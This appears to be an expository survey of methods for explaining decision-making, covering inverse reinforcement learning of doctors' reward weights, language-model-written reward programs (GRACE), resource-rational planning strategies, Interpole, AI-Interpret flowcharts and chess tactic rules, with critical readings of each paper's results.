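Trade-offs are central to medicine, because most treatments have both benefits and side effects. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a doctor's reward function as a weighted sum of the predicted consequences of each action. For a patient with history h and a possible action a,

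R(h, a) = w₁ × expected tumour volume after a + w₂ × expected side effects after a

The weights on tumour volume and side effects are both negative because the doctor wants less of each. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, treatment would lead to a tumour volume of 0.4 and side effects of 0.5, while no treatment would lead to a tumour volume of 0.6 and side effects of 0.3.

| Doctor | w₁ | w₂ | Reward for treating | Reward for not treating |
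|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| Cautious | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.47 | −0.39 |

If they consider only the next step, the aggressive doctor treats this patient and the cautious one doesn't. The two weights summarise the difference between the doctors in terms both would recognise.

Medical records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. A neural network therefore has to predict what would have happened under the alternatives, and its training has to correct for doctors choosing treatments based on the patient's condition. A version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then finds the reward function's weights. The method uses only existing records, so it requires no experiments on patients.

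The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and its outcome. If a doctor withheld a drug because a patient looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, the network's estimate of the drug's effects could be wrong, and the weights would then be wrong too. Even if the weights are right, a reader can't compute a particular patient's reward from the readable formula alone, because its features are predictions from a network that isn't readable.

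Bica and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 simulated patient histories, using a simulated doctor with weights of −0.3 and −0.7. The method recovered these weights better than the alternatives did, and a version that ignored patients' histories failed to recover them. They then applied it to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. The learned policy matched the doctors' decisions 83.4 per cent of the time. A method that also used patients' histories but had an unreadable reward matched them 75.3 per cent of the time, so the readable reward did not reduce accuracy in this comparison.

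The largest weight was on the patient's temperature and the next largest on white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues note that this agrees with medical guidelines, since both can be signs of a serious infection. The agreement makes the weights plausible, but it is a weak test because most doctors could have named these two signs without any data. It also does not show whether the weights would help anyone predict a colleague's prescriptions. Bica and colleagues claim only that doctors decide as if they were calculating weighted sums, not that they actually do so.

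### Reward programs written by a language model

A program can combine conditions, distances and arithmetic, so it can express more than a small tree or a list of weights. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a large language model to write reward functions in Python from demonstrations. GRACE stands for "Generating Rewards As Code". Earlier systems also had language models write reward programs, but they relied on a description of the task or on the true reward. GRACE works as follows:

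1. The language model reads some expert trajectories and writes a set of candidate reward functions.
2. The system scores each candidate on how well it separates expert states from other states, such as those a random policy visits. The score uses a discriminator like the one in adversarial IRL.
3. The system selects candidates, favouring those with high scores. It shows the language model their code, along with examples they got wrong and the rewards they gave, and the model writes corrected versions.
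4. The system keeps the best candidates and repeats the process, for up to 100 generations.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent with RL on the best reward function, adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, and continues the search.

This is an evolutionary search in which the language model provides the mutations. If a reward function separates the states correctly but an agent learns badly from it, GRACE can also prompt the language model to add partial rewards that increase along the expert's trajectory.

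Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table shows average returns over five runs for policies trained on the true reward, on GRACE's reward, and with two adversarial methods that had 200 expert trajectories each. The GRACE column shows results with Qwen3-Coder-30B; results with GPT-4o were slightly better on Hopper and worse on the other three robots.

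| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did best of the three learning methods on every robot except Humanoid, but some of the differences are small. On Walker, its standard deviation was 600, so its lead there could easily be due to chance. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers needed to describe Humanoid's state. Finding each reward function took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

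BabyAI is a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
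| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Across all 20 tasks, GRACE never did worse than GAIL, and it equalled or beat the true reward on 16. It could beat the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress towards it. The comparison with GAIL is not entirely fair, because GAIL's reward model had to learn from images, whereas GRACE's programs received a grid encoding the type and colour of every object. Some of GRACE's advantage may come from this input rather than from the use of code.

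The reward programs separated expert states from other states perfectly on all 20 tasks, including on recordings that GRACE had not used, but some were still wrong. For the two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the two balls, it sometimes rewarded picking them up and putting them down anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. But somebody has to notice an error before they can provide one, and reading the program could reveal it even when a score of 100 per cent gives them no reason to suspect it.

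The third test used three tasks in the clock app of AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. GRACE learned from recordings of people using real apps, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. Its rewards again separated the recorded states perfectly, but most of the negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the clock app would have done fairly well. Sapora and colleagues plot the average success of policies during training on these rewards but give no final figures.

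They do print the program for setting a timer. It has about 220 lines, most of which extract numbers from the screen's underlying text. The rest does the following:

- Work out the requested time from the user's instruction.
- Give 0.2 if the timer tab is open.
- Compare the digits entered so far with the requested ones, from left to right, stopping at the first mistake. Add up to 0.7, depending on the share that is correct.
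- Give 100 if all the digits match.

If the user asks for 5 minutes and 30 seconds, the agent gets 0.2 for opening the tab, 0.43 after typing 5, 0.67 after typing 53 and 100 after typing 530. A reader can easily distinguish the goal from the partial credit, which is hard with a table of shaped rewards. The reader can also see that the partial credit is harmless, because an episode lasts 20 steps and an agent that stopped at 53 could collect only about 13.

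The program gives the full reward even if the agent never starts the timer. Anyone who wanted a running timer could find this in the code and change it. The program also receives the user's instruction, so GRACE only had to infer how to recognise success, and did not have to work out from behaviour that the user wanted a timer for five and a half minutes.

The reward program for Hopper is much shorter but harder to understand, because it refers to measurements by number, such as "feature 5". Its comments are also misleading. One describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the line of code next to it subtracts from the reward. Across all the lines that use this feature, a value of −1 contributes −2.5 and a value of 1 contributes −2, so the positive value gets the higher reward, contrary to the comment.

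Sapora and colleagues call their reward programs inherently interpretable, but they report no study with people. A programmer could check the Hopper code line by line and find the error. Someone who can't read Python would have to rely on the comments, which the language model wrote and the search never tests.

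## Why does a known reward still leave the strategy unexplained?

Even if we know an agent's reward function exactly and can read it easily, we may not know how the agent chooses. For example, an agent faces three closed boxes, each of which holds 10 or 0 with equal chance. She can open as many as she likes, at a cost of 1 each, and then keeps one box, opened or not. Her reward is whatever is in that box minus what she spent on opening. The table compares four strategies. The last column gives the opening cost an observer would infer after watching her many times, if the observer knew the odds and the prizes and assumed that she plays optimally.

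| Strategy | Average prize | Average boxes opened | Average earnings | Inferred cost per box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at most two, stopping at a 10 | 8.75 | 1.5 | 7.25 | Between 0 and 2.5 |
| Open boxes until a 10 appears | 8.75 | 1.75 | 7 | 0 |
| Open all three | 8.75 | 3 | 5.75 | 0 or less |
| Open none | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 or more |

The best strategy is to open at most two boxes. If two boxes are empty, she will keep the third whatever it holds, so she gains nothing by paying to look inside. The reward function is the same in all four rows, so knowing it doesn't reveal which strategy she uses.

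The observer's inference is right only for the optimal player. A player who always opens all three boxes sometimes finds a 10 in the first and keeps opening them, although no other box can beat it. An observer who assumes optimal play must conclude that opening boxes is free or that the player enjoys it. But the player dislikes paying as much as anyone and has a poor rule for when to stop.

This mistake affects what the observer would do to help her. If she enjoyed opening boxes, it would be best to leave her alone. Since she doesn't, advising her to stop at a 10 would raise her average earnings from 5.75 to 7.

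### Strategies as policies over computations

Recalling a fact or imagining an outcome is less visible than opening a box, but all three take time and may improve the decision. All three count as computations in the metalevel MDPs of Skirzyński and colleagues, where the states are beliefs. Each computation reduces the agent's reward, and she eventually stops computing and takes the best option.

For the boxes, a belief consists of three probabilities, one for each box holding a 10. Each starts at 0.5 and goes to 1 or 0 when she opens the box, so there are 27 possible beliefs. We can find the best policy by working backwards:

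- **Two boxes opened, both empty.** Stopping is worth 5. Opening the last box is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so she should stop.
- **One box opened, and empty.** Stopping is worth 5. Opening another is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so she should open it.
- **No box opened.** Stopping is worth 5. Opening one is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 7.25, so she should open it.

Once she has found a 10, she should always stop. The same calculation for 20 boxes with different odds would cover about 3.5 billion beliefs. For large problems, researchers therefore approximate the best policy with reinforcement learning. Skirzyński and colleagues built the AI-Interpret algorithm to turn such policies into flowcharts.

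Their standard for a good strategy is *resource-rationality*, the idea that people should make the best possible use of limited time and mental capacity. For a strategy h, an environment E and an agent with brain B,

RR(h, E, B) = average u(result) − average cost(t, ρ)

where u(result) is the utility of the outcome, t is the time at which the agent stops deliberating, and ρ stands for the mental resources that the strategy uses or ties up until then. In the box example, this is the average prize minus the average number of boxes opened.

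A strategy is *resource-rational* if it has the highest average RR of all the strategies the agent can carry out, so which strategy qualifies can depend on what she can do. If she has to decide in advance how many boxes to open, she can't stop early at a 10. She then earns 6.5 on average by opening one box, 6.75 by opening two and 5.75 by opening three. Opening exactly two is resource-rational for her, even though a more flexible agent could earn 7.25.

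A reward function that includes the cost of every computation determines a resource-rational agent's strategy, apart from ties such as which box to open first. But to infer the strategy this way, we would need to know those costs, know which strategies the agent can carry out, and be sure that she uses the best of them. Skirzyński and colleagues use the theory to find strategies that people should adopt but may not already use. There is also a version of the unknown-planner problem, because an observer who can choose the costs freely can make a bad strategy look resource-rational. For example, if the observer sets the cost to zero, the agent who opens every box looks resource-rational.

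One remedy is to test whether any plausible cost fits the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust describe a method from Hoiles and colleagues (2020) for agents that gather information at a cost before they act. It checks whether some reward function and information cost together explain the agent's choices and, if so, estimates both. An agent who opens all three boxes would fail such a test if opening had any cost.

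### Is the reward the best definition of a task?

Ng and Russell preferred rewards to policies because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase quoted in The Gradient. A McGill University lecture (2024) lists this view as a presupposition of learning skills through IRL. Rawat and Rust quote a related passage, according to which the reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior".

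A reward function defines a task better than a policy does, because a policy is a solution to the task. But describing an agent's behaviour requires the transition probabilities and a planner as well as the reward function, and all three count towards the length of the description.

In chess, the reward is far more succinct than the policy. The reward is three numbers and the rules of the game are short, whereas a policy has to cover every position. For the can-collecting robot, the policy is more succinct. "Search on high, recharge on low" describes its behaviour completely, but deriving this from the rewards takes a table of seven rows and a discount factor. Learned rewards can also be enormous, like the one in the Google Maps study. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities is always a reward function that fits its behaviour perfectly, but that reward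 is the policy in another form and is no more succinct.

The claim that rewards are robust and transferable has better support. One example is the four-legged robot that learnt to crawl using a reward from adversarial IRL. Rawat and Rust also cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who estimated preferences from the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. They also cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who found that rewards learnt from human drivers guided a self-driving system well in situations it had not met in training.

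Transfer to a new environment depends on having the right reward, not just one that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car with a reward function learnt in a city. If that function mixes up the drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may drive badly in the countryside.

Strategies can also transfer to new problems, within limits. "Open boxes until you find a 10 or only one closed box is left" is optimal for two or more boxes and any cost between 0 and 2.5. Someone who follows this rule doesn't have to calculate anything when a fourth box is added. If the cost rises to 3, the rule becomes bad, and only someone who knows the reward can work out that opening nothing is better.

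A reward function is therefore the right tool for retraining an agent or working out what it should do in a new environment. It is much less useful to a person who wants to follow, teach or check a procedure. The agent who opens all three boxes already knows the prizes and the cost, so restating the reward function won't give her what she needs, which is a rule for when to stop. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors order scans at the right time learns little from being told that they dislike both scans and wrong diagnoses.

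Rawat and Rust report that Remonda and colleagues (2021) trained RL agents to race cars, with a reward based on lap time. The agents matched human drivers' speed but controlled the car in fundamentally different ways. Rawat and Rust conclude that the designed reward left out trade-offs that people make. They may be right, but people could also have the same goal as the agents and pursue it differently, perhaps because they react more slowly. We can't tell from lap times which explanation is right.

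### Fixing the reward and estimating the biases

An observer who already knows that opening a box reduces the reward by 1 need not assume that the agent likes opening boxes, and can instead ask how its play differs from the best play. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalises this approach. It divides a planner's inputs into *normative* parameters, which the investigator sets, and *descriptive* parameters, which the method estimates from behaviour. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the reward function is the only descriptive parameter. In medicine, an investigator may be able to specify the cost of a test and the harm of a wrong diagnosis, and may be more interested in how doctors' decisions fall short of the ideal.

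Their main example assumes that processing information is costly for the agent and estimates three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value for an ideal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, 1/α | Readiness to depart from default actions, such as a clinical guideline, for more reward | Very large |
| Optimism, 1/β | How far the agent's picture of the world leans towards versions in which it does well | 0 |
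| Adaptivity, 1/η | Readiness to change beliefs after a surprise | Very large |

An optimistic agent multiplies the probability of each possible model of the world by exp(K/β), where K is the return it expects if that model is true. For example, a doctor might think two models of a blood test equally plausible and expect a return of 6 under one and 5 under the other. With β = 1, she gives the more favourable model a weight of 73 per cent, but with β = 100 the weights stay almost equal. A large positive β therefore means little optimism, and a negative β means pessimism.

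Jarrett and colleagues tested the method on simulated doctors who must decide whether a patient is ill. Half the patients are ill, and each test is right 70 per cent of the time. Each test subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. After two positive tests the probability of illness is 84 per cent, but an unbiased doctor waits for a third, which raises it to 93 per cent.

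Two biased doctors tend to diagnose illness after only two positive tests, but for different reasons. One overestimates how accurate the tests are. If she thought they were right 80 per cent of the time, for instance, she would put the probability of illness at 94 per cent after two positives. The other interprets the results correctly but is willing to diagnose with less certainty. The first doctor needs to be told how accurate the test is, while the second needs to wait for more evidence.

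Bayesian IRL could not distinguish the two doctors. It estimated the ratio between the rewards for wrong and right diagnoses as −2.70 for the optimist and −2.60 for the other doctor, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 on each. The true ratio was −3.60. Both doctors therefore appeared to care too little about mistakes, although their reward function was the ideal one. The method that models biases did distinguish them, but it had two advantages. It was given the true reward, and the simulated doctors had exactly the kinds of bias it can represent.

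Jarrett and colleagues then applied it to records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which cover 1,737 patients seen every six months. At each visit the doctor decides whether to order an MRI brain scan. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's condition.

| Patients | β | Optimism, 1/β |
|---|---|---|
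| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.0017 |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 |

The researchers conclude that doctors are less optimistic about patients in these three groups, and note that all three are known to be at higher risk. But all three groups are almost indistinguishable from 0 on the optimism scale, so the apparently large differences between them mean very little. The contrast with patients as a whole is more substantial, but it depends on the rewards that the researchers chose. If doctors consider a scan more worthwhile for a patient over 75, the method has to attribute the extra scans to a bias rather than a preference, because the reward is fixed. Ordinary IRL makes the opposite error when it treats a strategy as a preference.

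### Beliefs and thresholds without a reward

In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) leave out the reward function. They argue that a reward describes a task, whereas someone trying to understand a doctor wants an explanation of individual actions. Their 2021 method, Interpole, uses a record of test results and decisions to estimate how the doctor updates her beliefs about the patient after each result (*decision dynamics*) and the levels of belief at which she switches from one action to another (*decision boundaries*).

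The updating rule is Bayes' rule, but with the doctor's own ideas of how the disease develops and how accurate the tests are, which may be wrong. Interpole then assigns each action a a point μ_a among the possible beliefs. If b is her current belief,

P(a | b) ∝ exp(−k × squared distance from b to μ_a)

so she is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest. A large k means that she switches abruptly at the boundary, and with k = 0 she chooses at random. For example, if the point for "order another test" is at a 70 per cent risk of disease and the point for "send the patient home" is at 10 per cent, the boundary is halfway between them, at 40 per cent. Medical guidelines often tell doctors to test further if there is a "significant" risk, and Interpole can estimate what doctors take that to mean.

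Hüyük and colleagues showed the value of separating beliefs from boundaries by simulating a doctor who overestimates a test's accuracy. The test misses 40 per cent of cases, but she thinks it misses only 20 per cent. She starts undecided and declares the patient healthy after two negative results. She believes a negative result is three times as likely from a healthy patient as from an ill one, so two of them make her 90 per cent sure. A rival method that assumed she knew the test's true accuracy estimated her confidence at only about 70 per cent, which would make her seem reckless. Interpole correctly found a threshold of about 90 per cent, but Hüyük and colleagues had to give it her initial belief, because the data could not separate that from her view of the test's accuracy.

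They also used the Alzheimer's records, with three possible conditions: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. They counted a diagnosis as belated if a doctor had skipped a scan that the estimated policy favoured, and a later scan made the diagnosis nearly certain. This happened to 6.5 per cent of patients. In one case, the doctor could have known 12 months earlier. They also judged that 19 per cent of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. Among patients who had shown signs of impairment since their first visit, the figure was 26 per cent.

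A reward function alone could not have picked out these cases, but they are better treated as leads than as findings. Given one visit with a scan and one without, Interpole assigns the higher probability of a scan to the correct visit only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Although it is readable, it performs almost as well as an opaque neural network, which scored 61 per cent, and better than two methods that inferred rewards, which scored 51 and 54. But none of these models predicts the doctors' decisions well. The breakdowns by sex are also inconsistent. Belated diagnosis rates of 7.2 per cent for women and 6.0 per cent for men imply that about half of the affected patients were women, yet Hüyük and colleagues report 39 per cent.

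A clinician they consulted raised a more basic difficulty. According to international guidelines, doctors scan such patients to rule out causes other than degenerative disease. Interpole's three conditions don't include any of these other causes, so it could class a scan as unnecessary even if the scan had served its purpose.

This clinician was one of nine, from four countries, who compared different ways of presenting the results. All nine preferred a diagram of the doctor's changing beliefs to a list of tests and decisions. Seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function for representing the policy. These preferences may partly reflect the format. One clinician said that pictures are always easier than tables, and another liked the diagram but found its scale hard to interpret. The survey did not test whether either representation helped the clinicians predict a decision.

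Both papers present their models as descriptions of how people effectively behave, not how they think. The simulated patients in *Inverse Decision Modeling* show how much the two can differ. A doctor who knows that the test is right 70 per cent of the time should keep testing until one kind of result is three ahead of the other. She could do this by calculating probabilities and comparing them with a threshold, or by simply counting the results. Interpole would describe either method in terms of beliefs and boundaries, and the description would fit her behaviour equally well in both cases. The counting rule would be much easier to use for training a new doctor.

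## How are readable descriptions of a strategy produced?

Most automatic methods look for rules like the doctor's counting rule by imitation. They start with a record of an agent's choices and a domain-specific language (DSL), a fixed vocabulary of conditions and actions, and search for a short combination of these conditions and actions that reproduces the choices.

Two systems from 2018 applied this idea to neural networks. VIPER, by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, trains a decision tree to copy a network's actions. Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning, by Verma and colleagues, searches for a program that does the same, and it found if-then-else rules that performed well in a car-racing simulator. Both describe what an agent does in each situation. More recent work also describes which information an agent looks at when planning, in what order, and when it stops looking.

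### From a policy to a flowchart

Skirzyński and colleagues developed their algorithm, AI-Interpret, on a game in which a monkey climbs a tree and collects a reward at each node it passes. Each of the tree's three branches has two nodes in a row and then forks to two more, so there are 12 nodes and six possible paths. The rewards are hidden, and the player can pay $1 of game money to click on a node and see its reward. Playing well means clicking on the right nodes and stopping at the right time.

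The researchers first computed the optimal strategy by solving a metalevel Markov decision process with more than 16 million possible beliefs. People could not read the resulting policy, so the researchers recorded 64 rounds of its play and wrote a domain-specific language whose grammar combined 41 basic conditions into 14,206 longer ones. One of these is "Is this node on the highest level among the unopened nodes?"

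AI-Interpret turns each recorded choice into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each condition in the DSL. The example below uses the three-box game from the previous section and only three conditions. The player uses the best strategy, which is to open at most two boxes and stop at a 10.

| Situation | Possible action | Box is closed | A 10 has appeared | It is the only closed box | Did she do it? |
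|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Open the first box | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| First box empty | Open the second | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| First box holds 10 | Open the second | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| First two boxes empty | Open the third | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The formula "the box is closed, and no 10 has appeared, and it is not the only closed box" is true of both actions she took and false of the two she rejected. She stops when no available action satisfies the formula.

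AI-Interpret finds such formulas with Logical Program Policies (LPP), a method published by Silver and colleagues in 2019. LPP treats the actions an agent took as positive examples and the ones it passed over as negative examples, then trains a decision tree to separate them. Each route through the tree that ends in "yes" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and multiple routes are joined by "or". LPP then chooses the formula that is most probable given the demonstrations and a prior probability for each condition. AI-Interpret modifies LPP by counting an action as a negative example only if the original policy rates it as worse. In plain LPP, opening the second box first would count as a negative example merely because the player happened to start with the first.

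A few odd demonstrations can prevent LPP from finding any formula, because the DSL may have no conditions that fit them. AI-Interpret therefore looks for a large part of the behaviour that a simple formula can describe:

1. Turn every demonstrated choice into a list of ones and zeros.
2. Group similar lists into clusters, and ignore any cluster with less than 2.5 per cent of the demonstrations.
3. Score each cluster by multiplying the probability of the best formula for it by its share of the demonstrations.
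4. Run LPP on all the remaining clusters together, first with one condition per "and" list, then with two, and so on up to five.
5. Simulate 100,000 rounds with each formula to estimate its average return. Among the formulas within 2.5 percentage points of the best, choose the one with the fewest conditions.
6. If this formula earns at least 70 per cent of the original policy's return, output it. Otherwise, drop the cluster with the lowest score and go back to step 4.

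The user can change the percentages in steps 5 and 6, as well as the limit of five conditions, to trade performance for simplicity. The researchers then translated the formulas into questions by hand and drew them as flowcharts. They did this for three versions of the game, which differ in where the rewards vary most.

| Rewards vary most | Strategy in the flowchart | Average score | Optimal policy's score |
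|---|---|---|---|
| On the top level (−48 to 48) | Click top-level nodes until a 48 appears | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| On the first level (−48 to 48) | Click all three first-level nodes | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Equally everywhere (−10 to 10) | Click lower nodes on the best path until a 10 appears, then check the two nodes above it; stop if the best path includes the 10 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

The second strategy's average score is 28.5. Each first-level reward is −48, −24, 24 or 48 with equal probability, so the best of three averages 31.5, and the clicks subtract 3. A player who stopped clicking after finding a 48 would save about 0.7 clicks per round. That gain is 2.3 per cent of the optimal return, just under the 2.5 per cent that would justify a longer formula in step 5.

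Skirzyński and colleagues say that all three strategies perform almost as well as the optimal policy. This is fair for the first two, but the third scores a quarter less than the optimal policy.

They also compared AI-Interpret with plain LPP on 12 versions of the problem, running each method ten times per version. LPP found a formula in 26 of its 120 runs. A method that discarded demonstrations at random until LPP succeeded found a formula in 40 of its runs. AI-Interpret found one in all 120, and its formulas earned 87 per cent of the optimal return on average. The corresponding decision trees averaged fewer than three nodes but were based on only 59 per cent of the demonstrated choices.

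### Tests of the flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues ran four experiments with people recruited online. In the first three, one group could use the flowchart during ten test rounds, while people in a control group had to find their own strategies. In the fourth, the comparison group received feedback after each round. If a player's first move was not on the best path, a message gave the right direction and the player had to wait before continuing.

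The researchers measured *click agreement*, the share of a player's clicks that matched the flowchart, with a penalty for clicking too little. They also measured the expected score, the value of the best path given what the player had uncovered, minus the cost of the clicks. The table shows medians for the comparison group first, then the flowchart group.

| Rewards vary most | People analysed | Click agreement | Expected score |
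|---|---|---|---|
| On the top level | 157 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 33.25 → 36.80 |
| On the first level | 146 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.85 → 24.45 |
| Equally everywhere | 119 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.00 → 6.20 |
| All three versions, compared with feedback | 440 | 34.9% → 49.8% | 14.25 → 20.10 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in score in the second experiment (p = 0.14). The researchers also analysed the three versions in the fourth experiment separately. In the version with the most varied rewards on the first level, the flowchart made no significant difference to agreement or score. They suggest that it had little effect there because people inspect the nearest rewards first even without it.

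The scores are better evidence that people understood the flowcharts than the click agreement is. The flowchart groups had instructions to follow the chart and earned a bonus for doing so, whereas the comparison groups earned a bonus for their scores. Some of the difference in agreement may therefore come from obedience rather than understanding. But the flowchart groups also scored higher, even though their bonus didn't depend on their scores.

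People did not always carry out the strategy, even with a simple flowchart. In the second experiment, clicking on all three first-level nodes and then stopping would have earned an average of 28.5 points, but the median score of participants with the flowchart was 24.45. The third flowchart was more complicated, and the researchers trained participants on its terms beforehand. That experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the others, and the analysis excluded the one-fifth of participants who needed at least four attempts at a quiz. Participants could also see the flowchart throughout the test rounds, so the experiments show that people can use it as an aid, but not that they would remember the strategy without it.

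The feedback in the fourth experiment was about where to move, not which nodes to click on, so it was a weak way to teach planning. Lieder, one of the researchers, had already worked on tutoring software that gives feedback on how people reach a decision. Comparing the flowcharts with that software would have been a harder test.

Like the player who opens all three boxes, the control groups in the experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues already knew what gained and lost them points. IRL could at best have recovered the same facts from the optimal policy's clicks, while the flowchart supplied the rule they lacked. The results therefore suggest that IRL's output would have helped people less than the flowchart did, but the experiments did not compare the two methods. To confirm this directly, researchers would have to give a third group the output of an IRL method.

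Producing the flowchart still requires the reward function. The researchers used it to compute the optimal policy, and AI-Interpret uses it again to measure the reward from following each formula.

### Describing how people plan

Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, adapted the method to find the strategies that people already use. They had only a record of what people clicked on, not a policy they could run as often as they liked. People also use different strategies, most of which are not optimal.

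The Human-Interpret algorithm first sorts the records into clusters and fits a softmax policy to each. These policies resemble the choice rules in IRL, except that their weights apply to features of the clicks rather than to the resulting rewards. Human-Interpret then generates demonstrations from each fitted policy and passes them to a modified version of AI-Interpret.

Human-Interpret replaces the required return with a limit on the difference between the formula's average score and that of the fitted policy. Someone who plans badly might average 1 point per round, and a formula that averages 30 would meet a requirement to earn 70 per cent of that, although it would describe a much better planner. In the experiment below, the limit was 20 per cent of the optimal score, or about 8 points.

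For example, suppose a player sees the rewards 24, −48, −24 and 48 at four end nodes, which are the last nodes on each path, and then stops clicking. The highest possible reward is 48. If many rounds follow this pattern, the algorithm can describe them in three stages:

- **Formula.** The node is unopened, and it is an end node, and the maximum has not appeared.
- **Procedure.** The node is unopened, and it is an end node, *until* the maximum appears.
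- **Sentence.** Click on unopened end nodes, and repeat this step until the last one uncovers a 48.

A player has to test every possible click against the formula, whereas the procedure lists the steps in order. Becker and colleagues developed the conversion from formula to procedure in 2022, after finding that people understood procedures more easily than flowcharts. The last stage replaces each condition with an English phrase from a dictionary that the researchers wrote by hand.

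Some descriptions are less informative. If players open all the nodes nearest the start and then do various things, the output may be an instruction to open those nodes and then either stop or click at random, where the second half only means that the algorithm found no pattern.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested Human-Interpret on data from 180 people who had each played 30 rounds of a game in which rewards varied most at the end nodes. Jain and colleagues (2022) had already catalogued 79 strategies in the same data by hand, which took about 120 days. The automatic analysis took 20 days, including about two weeks to study the problem and prepare the DSL. Its final step kept only strategies that appeared in at least seven of ten runs. This typically left five strategies, four of which were in the catalogue.

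| Strategy | Share according to Human-Interpret | Share according to the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Open end nodes until a 48 appears | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| The same, opening neighbouring end nodes together | 31% | 0.36% |
| Don't click at all | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| Click at random | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Open all end nodes, neighbours together, without stopping at a 48 | 6.3% | Not listed |

According to the catalogue, the four matching strategies account for 51.3 per cent of people's planning operations. Nearly all of this comes from two of them, opening end nodes until a 48 appears and not clicking at all. Two of the four, random clicking and no clicking, add little to what is known about how people plan. But the method found the most common strategy without being given strategies to look for, which makes it useful as a first pass over a large dataset.

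The shares in the second column are less reliable than they look. Only 46 per cent of the choices in the "don't click" cluster agree with its description. The algorithm described the fitted policy accurately, but that policy was a poor model of the people in the cluster. The researchers think the error for the strategy of opening neighbouring end nodes together may be in the catalogue, which probably counted many of these rounds under the more general strategy in the first row.

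The paper is inconsistent about precision and recall, but both can be calculated from its counts. Four of the five outputs were right, a precision of 80 per cent. Recall was 40 per cent because the method found four of the ten catalogued strategies that had appeared at least once in 21 runs. Measured against all 79 catalogued strategies, recall would be about 5 per cent, but the algorithm could not have found all 79 because it considered at most 20 clusters to save computing time.

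### Chess tactics

One short procedure can cover all of a small planning game, but not chess. Chess players learn tactics that apply only when a certain pattern is on the board. For example, if a piece can move to a square where it would attack both the king and another piece, the player should consider that move, called a fork. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) write each tactic as a logical rule that suggests up to three moves if its pattern is present and none otherwise.

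Krishnan and Martens did not fit these rules to any player's games. They adapted seven patterns from PAL, a 1992 program by Morales that learns chess patterns from labelled examples. They then tried the rules on 325,830 positions from online games and measured two things. *Coverage* is the share of positions in which a tactic applies. *Divergence* measures how much worse its moves are than the best ones, as judged by a chess program:

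Divergence = average over matching positions of [error₁ + 0.63 × error₂ + 0.5 × error₃]

where each error is the difference in value between a suggested move and the program's choice. The researchers used two programs as judges. Stockfish 14 is very strong, and this version of Maia imitates beginners. Both looked only one move ahead.

| Tactic | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
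|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 0.96 | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 0.45 | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 0.32 | 676 | 4.7 |
| Reveal a check from another piece | About 0 | 339 | 18.6 |
| Reveal a threat from another piece | 0.96 | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer (check the king to expose a piece behind it) | 0.22 | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin a piece against its king | 0.79 | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 1 | 328 | 8.3 |

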